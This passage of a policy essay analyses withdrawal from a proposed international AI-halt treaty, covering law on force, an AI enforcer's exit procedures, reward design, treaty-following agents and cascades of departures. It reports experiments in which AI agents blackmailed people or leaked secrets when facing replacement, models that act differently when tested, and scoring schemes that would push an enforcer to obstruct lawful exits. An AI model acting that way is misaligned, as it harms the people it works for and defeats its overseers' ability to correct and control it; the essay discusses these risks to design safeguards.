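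Supporters of the draft can answer that the right to leave never included a right to build superintelligence. If no country may build it, a departing state loses nothing that a non-party had. This position is coherent, but it means that a state can resign only from the agreement's institutions and remains bound by the ban. It would be more honest to write the ban as a permanent duty and allow withdrawal from the rest, so that governments know what they are signing. Letting a departing state keep its clusters, locked so that they can only run existing models, would also narrow the gap between leaving and cheating, because it would lower *V*.

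### Whether the members can act against a state that has left

Under Articles 34 and 35 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no duties for a state outside it unless that state expressly consents in writing. This is a serious obstacle to enforcing an AI agreement against countries that never joined. Scher and colleagues want the halt to cover every country because they think a deal between the United States and China alone would fail within a couple of years as others caught up.

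Unlike a state that never joined, a former member consented in writing to the paragraph that keeps it exposed to force. Duties that survive withdrawal are lawful for the same reason. But the ban on the use of force is one of the few rules that states can't contract out of, and Article 53 of the Convention voids any treaty that conflicts with such a rule. The closest precedent may be the African Union's founding act, in which members accept that the Union may intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, but that power applies only to current members. International lawyers disagree about whether a government can give binding consent to an attack that comes years later, if it objects at the time of the attack.

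The draft relies mainly on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter. It describes superintelligence anywhere on earth as a threat to every party and concludes that the speed of the threat may justify acting first. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not one. Many governments accept self-defense against an attack that is about to happen, under an old test that the need to act must leave no time for deliberation. Destroying a capability before anyone has decided to use it goes further than that test allows. Israel gave this kind of justification for bombing an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike.

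The draft's commentary lists the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in June 2025 as precedents. These show that powerful states sometimes act without clear legal justification, so they are better evidence of what would happen to a former member than of what would be lawful.

The commentary's best precedent is Resolution 1718, which the Security Council adopted after North Korea's nuclear test in 2006. It imposed sanctions and ordered North Korea to behave as NPT parties must, whatever its status under the treaty. But the resolution's authority came from the UN Charter, which North Korea had accepted and never left, and it did not authorize force. Members of an AI agreement could also seek a Security Council order, although the United States, China or Russia could veto any order aimed at itself or a friendly state.

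Article XII therefore adds little to the members' rights against a former member. They don't need the treaty if self-defense covers their action, and the treaty probably can't supply the right otherwise. The article does change the behavior of the other parties, who promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as provocation and not to retaliate. A state that has left is no longer bound by that promise, so the country under attack would be among the few free to respond with force.

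The article's wording is also a problem, because it permits action against a non-party whose activities are "in violation of" the agreement's limits, and a state outside an agreement can't violate it. People would understand what the drafters meant, but an enforcer that applied Article 34 strictly could conclude that no former member ever meets the test, and one that ignored Article 34 could treat every country as bound. The text should describe the forbidden conduct instead of using the word "violation."

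For these reasons, an enforcer should not have the power to attack a former member, even if the members keep that option for themselves. It can report what it observes from outside that state, with an estimate of how often such evidence is misleading. Governments would decide how to respond and be accountable for the decision.

### A twelve-month departure

Suppose a member with 100,000 H100 chips gives notice under a twelve-month rule like MIRI's, and the exit takes effect on schedule even if some checks are unfinished.

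| Time | What the enforcer does | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Receives the depositary's certificate of the notice, starts the clock and informs every party | The depositary |
| Week 1 | Limits the state's chips to running existing models, except for training runs that inspectors approve | The inspectors |
| Months 1 to 3 | Compares the state's chips, chipmaking equipment and copies of shared models with its own records | The inspectors, after a visit |
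| Months 3 to 10 | Tracks shipments of returned chips into sealed storage abroad | The officials in charge of storage |
| Month 11 | Lists what it has confirmed and what it has not | A panel of officials |
| Exit date | Treats the state as a non-party and releases the chips that it may keep | The depositary |
| The month after | Demonstrates to the former member's engineers that its access has ended | The panel |

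The first-week lock on large training runs matters more than the chip shipments. A state that has shipped out 90% of its chips could still complete a run at the cap in about three days. Removing chips gradually gives almost no protection until nearly all of them are gone, so the enforcer has to impose the lock before the first shipment leaves.

A departing state owes its full duties until the exit date, but its benefits should end at different times. Deliveries of new chips should stop when the state gives notice, because otherwise it could stockpile them before leaving. Remote access to shared models should end last, a few months after the exit. Reports on whether the other members are complying should continue in full until the exit date. Without them, the state would have to guess what its rivals were doing and might stop complying early as a precaution.

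On the exit date, the enforcer should lose the technical means to act on the departing state, because an instruction to stop using its powers is not enough. The draft's commentary suggests some stronger barriers to withdrawal, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, and chips that stop working unless several countries keep approving them. If such a mechanism stays in place after the exit, other countries could still disable the former member's chips. The agreement should require a final code that permanently releases the chips the state may keep, and the state's engineers should test it on a sample before the exit date. Inspectors should also remove any sensors they installed, including replacements for the state's own, since a forgotten connection would let the enforcer act on a country it no longer has authority over.

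### When the departure goes off course

If the state breaks the limits during the notice period, the enforcer should treat the breach as it would any other party's, and the notice period should keep running. If an alleged breach paused it, a series of false alarms could hold a state in the agreement for years, and its rivals would have a reason to make accusations. A forbidden run that starts a few days before the exit is harder to handle, because it could finish after the enforcer's authority has ended. A panel of officials could postpone the exit once, by up to sixty days, if it found such a run still under way. MIRI gives a state five days to respond to an inquiry, so the panel could settle most accusations before the exit date.

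If the state takes back its notice, the enforcer should halt shipments, return the chips from storage and restore the benefits in the order it removed them. It can do this only if the earlier steps were reversible. Under *Article XV*, a state may meet its duty by rendering its chips permanently inoperable, and a state that did so in the third month would have no working chips to get back if it took back its notice in the tenth. Storage should therefore come first, and any destruction should wait until after the exit date, when the state can no longer take back its notice.

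If the parties dispute the state's status, the enforcer should keep monitoring and leave the training lock on, but take no step that it can't undo. The state's default status should depend on what is in dispute. If the question is whether a notice is genuine, the state should remain a party until the depositary confirms the notice, because a forged one could otherwise end a country's membership. If everyone accepts the notice but some members claim that the state hasn't finished disarming, the exit should go ahead on time, because otherwise any member could block a departure by objecting.

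The evidence of whether a state is still a party also needs protection. *Treaty-Following AI* cites 2025 studies of a network that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence AI models. It also cites tests in which leading chatbots repeated the network's false narratives at least a third of the time. The same method could fill the internet with reports that a country had left, or that its withdrawal was void. An enforcer that relied only on a single signed register would be immune to this, provided the register was secure.

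The most dangerous case is an attack by other members on the departing state. Article XII allows this during the notice period, when the target is still bound by its promise not to retaliate. The enforcer should not assist the attack or share the location and layout of data centers that the departing state disclosed as a member. It should record what happened, release the departing state from any duty to ship chips through a war zone, and keep the training lock in place. It should also treat the attack as a possible breach by the attacker and refer it to officials. Under the draft, an Executive Council would review the attack and decide by consensus, so the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. Drafters could exclude the attacker from the vote, but it is doubtful that either country would accept that.

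### What the enforcer's goal should count

An enforcer may not follow even good rules if its training rewards something else. Engineers usually train AI systems by scoring their behavior, and several natural ways of scoring an enforcer would give it a reason to interfere with lawful exits.

| What the score counts | Effect of a lawful exit | What the enforcer would learn to do |
|---|---|---|
| Number of members | One point lost | Find faults in the notice |
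| Runs above the cap anywhere in the world | Points lost if the former member trains | Delay the exit or act after it |
| Breaches by members | Points saved if the state often broke rules | Push difficult states out |
| Breaches detected | Fewer to find | Keep a likely cheat inside |
| Correct treatment of each state under the duties it owes that day | None | Follow the procedure |

If the enforcer lost a point for every run above the cap anywhere, and a departing state would carry out four a year after leaving, a technical objection that delayed the exit by six months would save two points. If the score instead counted only members' breaches, a state that committed three minor violations a year would improve it by leaving, so the enforcer would gain by recognizing the exit too early or harassing the state until it left. Neither distortion requires hostility to the state, since the system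 would be doing what its training had rewarded.

Scoring the enforcer's treatment of each state against the duties that apply that day removes these incentives, because a lawful exit changes which actions are correct without adding or subtracting points. Releasing a former member's chips on time then counts as much as stopping a forbidden run. But a departure involves many unusual steps, and a system that makes mistakes in 2% of them would lose points it could avoid by discouraging departures. Engineers could credit the enforcer with the score it would have earned had the state stayed, which would make it indifferent to whether the state leaves. People outside the system would have to calculate this credit, since an enforcer that estimated its own could learn to inflate it.

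The agreement's purpose can also bias the enforcer against a departing state. Under the Vienna Convention, an interpreter reads a treaty's terms in the light of its object and purpose. *Treaty-Following AI* recommends stating that purpose clearly, so that AI agents don't exploit gaps in the wording, and notes that when two readings are possible, good faith favors the one that gives the treaty effect. This is sound advice for a cap on training, but applied to an exit clause in an agreement meant to prevent human extinction, it would resolve nearly every doubt against the state that wants to leave. Drafters should write into the text that withdrawal is one of the agreement's purposes, and that the enforcer must refer doubts about withdrawal to people.

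Experiments described in the same article suggest that the risk is not only theoretical. Leading AI agents blackmailed people or leaked secrets when they faced replacement or a change in their assigned goals, often against direct orders. A state's exit resembles both situations because it takes away part of the enforcer's role. Engineers could rehearse withdrawals in simulation, but the article also warns that some models behave differently when they recognize a test. The enforcer's conduct during a real exit would therefore need an independent check, and officials would need to be able to carry out each step by hand.

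### Treaty-following agents when their state leaves

A treaty-following agent works for one government, unlike an enforcer that all the members share. Before it accepts a task, it identifies the treaty provisions the task might breach, compares their plausible interpretations, and estimates how likely a breach is. It refuses the task if that likelihood is above a level that the treaty or a tribunal has set.

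*Treaty-Following AI* does not settle what such an agent should do when its government withdraws. It leaves open when, where and how these treaties should allow withdrawal. It lists clauses on withdrawal, duration and termination among ordinary treaty provisions, and suspension among the possible consequences of a breach, but gives no instructions for the agents in either case. Its closest guidance concerns reservations and partial amendments, which it considers manageable as long as each state's agents know which version of the treaty applies to their state.

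The article's logic still implies part of an answer. A departing state remains bound until its exit date, so the agent should keep refusing a forbidden training run until then. After that date, the state can breach only duties that survive its withdrawal. During the notice period, the agent should help with lawful preparation, such as drafting the notice or planning how to replace shared services, because refusing would punish the state for using its right to leave.

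The agent shouldn't decide for itself whether a withdrawal has taken effect. The article predicts that states won't want agents that ignore national interests when several legal readings are defensible, and it warns that models tend to favor what their users want to hear. A ministry that wants to leave quickly could probably persuade such an agent that the notice period had already ended. The depositary's register should fix the date, and a tribunal could settle the remaining questions in advance. The article suggests that a treaty's tribunal rule on hypothetical cases before real ones arise, and it would be useful to include withdrawals among them.

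Someone also has to control the setting that tells the agents which treaty to follow. The article discusses locking certified models against changes but not how to unlock them. If the departing government can change the setting alone, it can release its agents from the treaty overnight, without waiting out the notice period. If the other members must approve the change, they could refuse even after a lawful exit. A time lock would avoid both problems. When the depositary certifies a state's notice, it would also issue a code that removes the treaty from the agents' instructions on the exit date. No member could cancel the code unless the state took back its notice.

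An explicit end matters even more in another arrangement the article considers, a non-binding agreement that AI agents treat as binding law. The Vienna Convention's rules on withdrawal wouldn't apply, so a government could lawfully abandon the agreement at once while its agents went on refusing its orders. Suspension also needs its own entry in the register, listing the duties it covers and the date it ends. Otherwise an agent might treat a three-month pause in one obligation as the end of the whole treaty, or keep refusing orders that the parties had agreed to allow.

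## Keeping the agreement working after a state leaves

A two-party treaty ends when either state leaves. In a larger agreement, once the enforcer has released a departing state, each remaining government has to decide whether it is still better off inside. That depends largely on how many members remain, how much the departed state mattered, and whether a government gains anything from restraint while a rival is free of it.

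### What members still gain by staying

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational for either country only if it is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Skeptics of an AI slowdown go further, arguing that the United States would have to race if it could not check on China. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes this view and disputes it. If the skeptics are right, an AI agreement could not survive the exit of either country.

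Whether a government should stay in the agreement after another state leaves depends on what it fears. Take ten states, each with a 2% chance per year of causing a global disaster if it develops AI without limits. If all ten do so, the yearly chance of disaster is about 18%. If only one leaves the agreement, the chance is 2%, and a second departure raises it to about 4%. A government that mainly fears an accident should stay, because following the first state out would double the danger. This calculation gives no reason to stay to a government that mainly fears domination by the state that left. Most governments would have both fears to different degrees, so they would differ in how many departures they could tolerate.

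A rival that is free of the agreement's limits may also gain less from that freedom than it seems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow so closely. They train on the output of American models and adopt methods that American companies have already proven, so they would have less to follow if those companies slowed down. The article concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it, if its companies' computing power were limited.

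ChinaTalk is discussing restraint without a treaty, but its argument suggests that the United States could stay under a cap for a while after China left. The argument doesn't hold if the United States leaves first, because its companies would pull ahead while the cap stopped Chinese companies from following. The leader's departure is therefore more dangerous.

The size of a departing state matters more than the number of states that remain. Suppose five members hold 50%, 25%, 10%, 5% and 5% of the world's advanced chips, and each stays only while the agreement covers at least 80% of the global total. If the two smallest states leave, coverage is still 85% and the others stay. If only the state with 25% leaves, coverage falls to 70% and the others leave too.

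The damage a state can do by leaving an AI agreement depends on more than its chips. According to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, one Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the machines for the most advanced kind of chip production, and it depends on mirrors from one German company. The Netherlands could do great damage by leaving the agreement and selling those machines to buyers outside it, even if it never trained a large model.

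### How one exit can empty an agreement

One state leaves an agreement that has ten members. Of the nine that remain, the least demanding will stay as long as at least one other member does. The next needs two others, the next three, and so on up to a state that needs nine.

Each of the nine remaining states now has eight partners, so the state that needs nine leaves. Each of the remaining eight then has seven partners, so the state that needs eight leaves. This continues until only the least demanding state is left, and it leaves too. Only the first state to leave wanted the agreement to end, and most of the members would have been content with a much smaller one.

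If the most demanding state needs only six others to stay in the agreement, instead of nine, then eight are enough for every remaining member, and nobody follows the first state out. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a model of this kind in 1978 to explain why one crowd riots and a nearly identical one does not. Average commitment is nearly the same in both versions of the example, so a survey of it would not reveal which agreement was at risk of further withdrawals. Diplomats would do better to find the member most easily prompted to leave and reassure it.

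Lowering that state's requirement to eight would have been enough. But either repair protects the agreement against only one departure. If another state then left for its own reasons, each remaining member would have only seven others, the state that needs eight would leave, and in most cases the agreement would unravel completely. To be sure that the agreement would survive two departures, the members would also have to reassure the state that needs eight, so that no state needed more than seven.

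It is hard to tell what each remaining government needs in order to stay, because governments keep this private and may not know it themselves until another state leaves. Rewarding nervous members also gives every member a reason to act nervous. Inexpensive reassurance with no resale value, such as better information about whether the others are complying, is less likely to encourage pretending than money or extra chips.

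### What happened after real departures

| Agreement | Departure | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 5 parties | Japan gave notice in December 1934 | The treaty ended for all five at the end of 1936 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 2 parties | United States, June 2002 | The treaty ended |
| NPT, about 190 parties | North Korea, 2003 (disputed) | Nobody followed |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 2 main parties | United States, August 2019 | The treaty ended |
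| Open Skies Treaty, 34 parties | United States, November 2020 | Russia left in December 2021; 32 parties continue |
| Paris Agreement, more than 190 parties | United States, November 2020 and again January 2026 | Nobody followed the first exit; the United States returned in between |
| Ottawa Convention, about 165 parties | Five states, December 2025 to February 2026 | About 160 parties remain |

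The end of a two-party treaty can also undermine related agreements. A day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 agreement on nuclear warheads that had never entered into force. The two countries had signed a new, looser treaty on warheads three weeks earlier, and the immediate damage was small. The longer-term damage is harder to judge. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal, but Russia might have built some of them anyway.

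The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The United States said that Russia had broken it, and complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build as many of these missiles as it liked. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a missile of the banned type. Russia promised not to deploy such missiles unless the United States did, and dropped the promise in August 2025. The commentary to *Article XV* uses the case to show that an agreement of unlimited duration can end quickly once a party leaves. It describes the 2025 decision as Russia announcing that it would no longer abide by the treaty, but the treaty had ended six years earlier. The informal promise that replaced it lasted those six years, which is shorter than most proposed AI halts.

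The Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, is the closest example of a cascade of withdrawals. After the United States left, the treaty was worth less to Russia, which could no longer fly over American territory. Russia asked the remaining members, most of them American allies, to guarantee that they wouldn't pass their pictures of Russia to Washington. It said it had not received satisfactory assurances, and it left a year after the United States did. The other 32 members stayed because they still gained something from flights over each other.

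No other state followed North Korea out of the NPT, even after North Korea tested a bomb. South Korea had the most reason to leave, and its president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said in January 2023 that the country might build its own nuclear weapons. That April the United States gave South Korea a larger say in nuclear planning and promised more visible deployments, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the treaty. This response almost exactly matches the model's recommendation. It also shows the drawbacks, since an outside protector had to bear the burden of reassurance and a government that talked about leaving got more than it would have by keeping quiet.

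The Paris Agreement survived the departure of the world's second-largest emitter. Each government sets its own climate target under the agreement, so a departure doesn't suddenly expose the others to danger. Nicaragua and Syria joined in the months after Donald Trump first announced that the United States would leave. But a departure can also lead other governments to stay and try less hard, which membership counts can miss.

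The five states that left the Ottawa Convention all border Russia, which never joined and was using mines in Ukraine. They didn't leave because the convention's membership was shrinking. In the model, an outside shock raised all five states' requirements at once, and reassurance from the other members, most of them far away, could not have lowered them. The defense ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states announced their recommendation to leave together in March 2025, so acting as a group may still have made leaving easier. Norway also borders Russia and stayed.

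Seven cases can't settle much, but they fit the idea that an agreement survives when its members still get something from one another. They give little support to the fear that any exit leads many other members to leave. An AI cap resembles the arms treaties more than the Paris Agreement, because members would closely watch a rival that left. It would also resemble the Ottawa case if a non-party were about to overtake several members at once.

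### Ending with the first exit or carrying on

Under the Washington Naval Treaty, one party's notice of termination ended the agreement for everybody. A state that leaves such a treaty frees its rivals too, which is a strong deterrent if it expects to lose the resulting race. The rule also protects the other parties, because none of them stays bound by accident after the balance has changed.

The deterrent failed with Japan, which wanted naval equality with Britain and the United States instead of three ships for every five of theirs. In 1940 the US Congress approved a 70% expansion of the American fleet, far beyond what Japan could match. The rule also lets the smallest member destroy the agreement, or demand something in return for staying. In the cascade example, it has the same effect as giving every state a requirement of nine.

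Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty doesn't end merely because its membership has fallen below the number it needed to enter into force, unless its text says otherwise. Drafters can set a minimum membership. The 1948 Genocide Convention, for example, would end if withdrawals left it with fewer than sixteen parties. For an AI agreement, it would make more sense to base the minimum on members' share of the world's advanced chips than on the number of states.

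A minimum coverage requirement can also let a small state end the agreement. If the agreement ends when coverage falls below 80% of the world's chips, and coverage is 81%, the departure of a state with 2% would end it. Drafters could instead require a conference within, say, thirty days of a breach, while the limits stay in force. They could also name the states whose exit ends the agreement, presumably the United States and China, and let it continue after any other departure. Smaller members may resent that privilege, but everyone would already know that the agreement had little chance without those two.

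### Limits that follow the departed state

The naval powers also tried a middle course between ending their limits and keeping them unchanged. In March 1936, after Japan had walked out of the talks, Britain, France and the United States signed a successor treaty that limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. The gun limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan didn't accept it by April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit rose. A separate clause let the parties exceed the tonnage limit if a state outside the treaty did. In 1938 they suspected that Japan was building bigger ships, and raised the limit to 45,000 tons.

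This kept three rivals inside a common set of limits until war began in Europe in 1939, but it had two faults that would matter for AI. First, Japan kept its ships secret, so the adjustment came late and was too small. The *Yamato*, which Japan had begun building in 1937, was about 64,000 tons. Second, the members didn't benefit equally. Britain had to order the guns for its new battleships before the deadline, so it used 14-inch guns, while the Americans had time to switch to 16-inch ones.

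An AI agreement could work the same way. The cap on training runs would rise to match the departed state's largest run, up to a ceiling, and members would vote on anything higher. Finke assumes that governments would loosen a cap gradually, and notes that a large enough increase is equivalent to ending the agreement. Without a ceiling, a departed state could therefore in effect repeal the agreement from outside by training ever larger models.

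Matching may be the best reassurance available to a member like the one that needs nine others, because it lets that member keep up without leaving. The other members keep their inspections, secure channels and whatever limits still apply.

If members may match a departed state's largest run, that state does best by hiding the run, as Japan hid its ships, so that the members stay under a low limit. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a rule with the opposite incentive. The United States would peg the quality of the chips it exports to the performance of China's own, so that the American advantage stays fixed. China would have a reason to show off its best chips, since better domestic chips would bring better imports. Because members could not rely on a departed state to reveal its largest run, they would have to match an estimate drawn from construction, power use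 and chip purchases, and agree in advance how much uncertainty to tolerate.

Matching can also intensify a race. Suppose the departed state always aims to be 10% ahead of the members' cap, and the cap always rises to meet it. After ten rounds the cap is 2.6 times its original level, and after forty-nine rounds it is more than a hundred times as high. The members have about twelve years to notice and renegotiate before that point if a round takes three months, but only seven weeks if it takes a day. Raising the cap only in response to runs the departed state has finished, not its announcements or plans, would slow the race to the speed at which people can build data centers.

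Members who mainly fear an accident might want the opposite response. Wagman proposes that governments agree to slow or pause specified development steps when warning signs appear, instead of negotiating a permanent limit on the pace of development. Such signs include AI doing rapidly more AI research on its own, AI systems getting better at manipulating their evaluations, and an unusual jump in chip use. If they appeared in a departed state, raising everyone else's limit would add to the danger, and the members might do better to leave the cap alone and spend more on defenses. Drafters can't satisfy both groups with one formula, but they could raise the cap for most purposes and keep a narrower ban on the kinds of research that worry everyone.

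### A pause instead of an exit

A government that wants temporary relief from one duty could suspend that duty instead of leaving the agreement. Inspectors would stay, and the other members would still see what it was doing. A worried government would probably find this nearly as reassuring as full compliance.

Suspensions tend to last a long time. In December 2007 Russia suspended its part in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft. The treaty had no procedure for suspension, so it set no deadline for Russia to return. The suspension lasted almost sixteen years, until Russia formally withdrew in November 2023, and the NATO members then suspended the treaty as well.

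A suspension should therefore expire automatically. On 24 November 2026, China extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, days before the pause was due to lapse. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* points out that letting it lapse would have allowed Beijing to retaliate for new American chip rules without announcing any restrictions. In an AI agreement, the limits should likewise return when a suspension ends, so that a state wanting to remain free of them would have to say so publicly and give notice of withdrawal.

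Even a one-month suspension would let a country with 100,000 H100 chips train a model with a hundred times the training compute allowed by the MIRI draft. Drafters could limit suspensions to particular training runs that inspectors observe, such as one to build a defense against a specific cyberattack.

### Chips as a reason to stay

An agreement is easier to hold together if its members value it. Scher and colleagues would let members keep access to existing AI, which gives governments a reason to stay as well as to join. This benefit makes a cascade of withdrawals less likely because it lowers the number of other members each government needs in order to stay.

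How long this would work depends on who can make chips. Researchers writing in Mint propose a "hardwired pause", under which factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making chips that can only run approved ones. Members would phase out the older chips. The researchers think this pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. A state that left after the phase-out would have plenty of hardware, but little of it would be useful in a race. To go well beyond today's frontier, it would need hundreds of thousands of training chips for months or years. The machines for making such chips are hard to smuggle because moving each one takes twenty trucks and three cargo planes. The other members would have time to respond and less reason to panic.

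The agreement would be most vulnerable before the phase-out is complete, because a departing state would still own chips that can train AI models. A member that controls a scarce material could also retaliate by restricting its supply. Only a few countries refine rare earths, for example, and China is the largest producer.

Threats can supplement benefits. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They say the United States should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling", meaning action to hold back Chinese AI, to obtain a deal that binds both sides.

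Salib's premise applies to staying in an agreement as well as to signing it. A cap that freezes today's ranking gives the second-place country a lasting reason to leave, whatever made it join. To keep that country in, either the terms must let it catch up in some respects, or the threat of punishment must stay credible for as long as the agreement lasts. The threat works only if complying spares the country the punishment. Critics of chip controls point out that the United States didn't impose them to obtain a pause, and that leverage produces a deal only if the other side trusts that the pressure will stop.

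Events since October make that trust harder to imagine. In mid-November, days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued rules to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips abroad or obtaining them through Singapore and several other countries. Beijing said the rules went against the two sides' consensus. According to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that overseas rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%. If Washington has already cut off those supplies, it can't threaten to do so when China leaves an agreement. It can only offer to restore them when China joins, which may be the better use of the rules.

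A country that lost a large share of its chips would also be set back less than the size of the penalty suggests because, as ChinaTalk notes, each step up in AI capability takes several times as much computation as the last. If a country's training computation would otherwise grow fourfold each year, losing 40% of it sets the country back about four and a half months. A government that expected a decisive advantage from leaving would accept that delay. Cutting off the country's supply of chipmaking machines would set it back further by slowing the growth of its computation.

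Penalties can also hurt the states that impose them. NDTV Profit describes a tacit bargain in which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps supplying critical minerals. If China left an agreement that required the remaining members to cut it off, they would have to give up those minerals, and the member with the most to lose might leave rather than comply. Drafters could have the others compensate that member from a reserve of materials or money that they build up beforehand.

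*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes a leading AI lab backed by both countries, which would give each a reason to stay in an agreement. A member that left would lose its share of the lab's work without anyone having to punish it. However, its scientists would take home what they had learned, so a departure would be more dangerous, even though the lab would make members more reluctant to leave. This arrangement would suit an agreement between countries that both expect to need the lab for a long time.

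### Terms for coming back

A later government may want to return. The United States left the Paris Agreement on 4 November 2020 and was a member again 107 days later, because a state needs only to file a document and wait thirty days. This easy return limited the damage from the first exit, but it also lowered the stakes of leaving, and the next Trump administration left again. In January 2026 it announced that it would also leave the underlying UN climate convention, which would make the next return harder, since only members of that convention can join the Paris Agreement.

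The Open Skies Treaty had the opposite problem. The Biden administration decided in May 2021 not to rejoin, citing Russian violations, and Russia formally gave notice of withdrawal the following month. If the United States had been able to rejoin quickly on the old terms, Russia might have stayed, though the two governments disagreed about much besides the treaty.

States have also left agreements and rejoined on better terms. Iceland left the International Whaling Commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation that exempted it from the ban on commercial whaling. Bolivia left a UN drug convention and returned in 2013 with a reservation that allows the chewing of coca leaf. Few people would worry about a similar exemption for a small country's AI industry, but other countries would ask for the same. A clause forbidding reservations on re-entry would prevent this.

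AI adds a problem that whaling doesn't have, because a state could leave, spend a month training a model at a hundred times the cap, and apply to return while keeping the model. Barring it for several years would punish this but would leave it unrestrained when the members most want it back. The members also couldn't verify that it had deleted the model.

A more workable rule would impose a returning state's duties at once and restore its benefits gradually. The state would accept the training cap and inspections on the day it applied to rejoin, which the Vienna Convention allows under its article on provisional application. It would regain chip deliveries and access to shared models over a year or two, and could run its new model only in monitored data centers. If that model were far ahead of everyone else's, the members might also raise their own cap once, so that the state gained no lasting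 lead by leaving and returning. That would reassure the members who stayed, but it would also lead to more capable AI everywhere.

### What an AI enforcer would speed up

In the ten-member example, the agreement survives if the most demanding state is reassured before it gives notice. Governments are slow to do this, but within minutes an AI enforcer could send each remaining member evidence that the other eight were still complying. It could also raise the cap by an agreed step, or release spare chips to the member most exposed to the departed state. Because the members would have approved these responses in advance, none would have to wonder whether its allies would help.

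The speed of AI enforcement could also destroy the agreement. Governments in a ten-state agreement might protect themselves by giving the enforcer standing instructions, such as "file our notice of withdrawal if fewer than nine others remain". If no person reviewed the notices, the first exit would trigger the second, and so on, until all nine remaining states had given notice within seconds. If each government instead waited for the previous exit to take effect, and the notice period were three months, the same cascade would take more than two years, and diplomats would have eight chances to stop it. A forged notice or a faulty count could start the automatic cascade even if no state had left.

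Automatic responses to a state's departure could trigger one another, as automated trades did on 6 May 2010, when the main American share index fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss, largely within half an hour. Regulators responded by requiring trading in a share to pause when its price moved too far too quickly. An AI agreement could include a similar pause. After a departure, the enforcer would make at most one automatic adjustment, then make no other changes for perhaps thirty days while governments met. Standing instructions to withdraw would have no effect, because only a new notice signed by officials would count.

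The state that left can keep building during the thirty-day pause. A government that doubted the pause would end in time might prepare to leave before any trouble started. Negotiators would therefore need to make the single adjustment allowed before the pause large enough to protect the most exposed member for a month.
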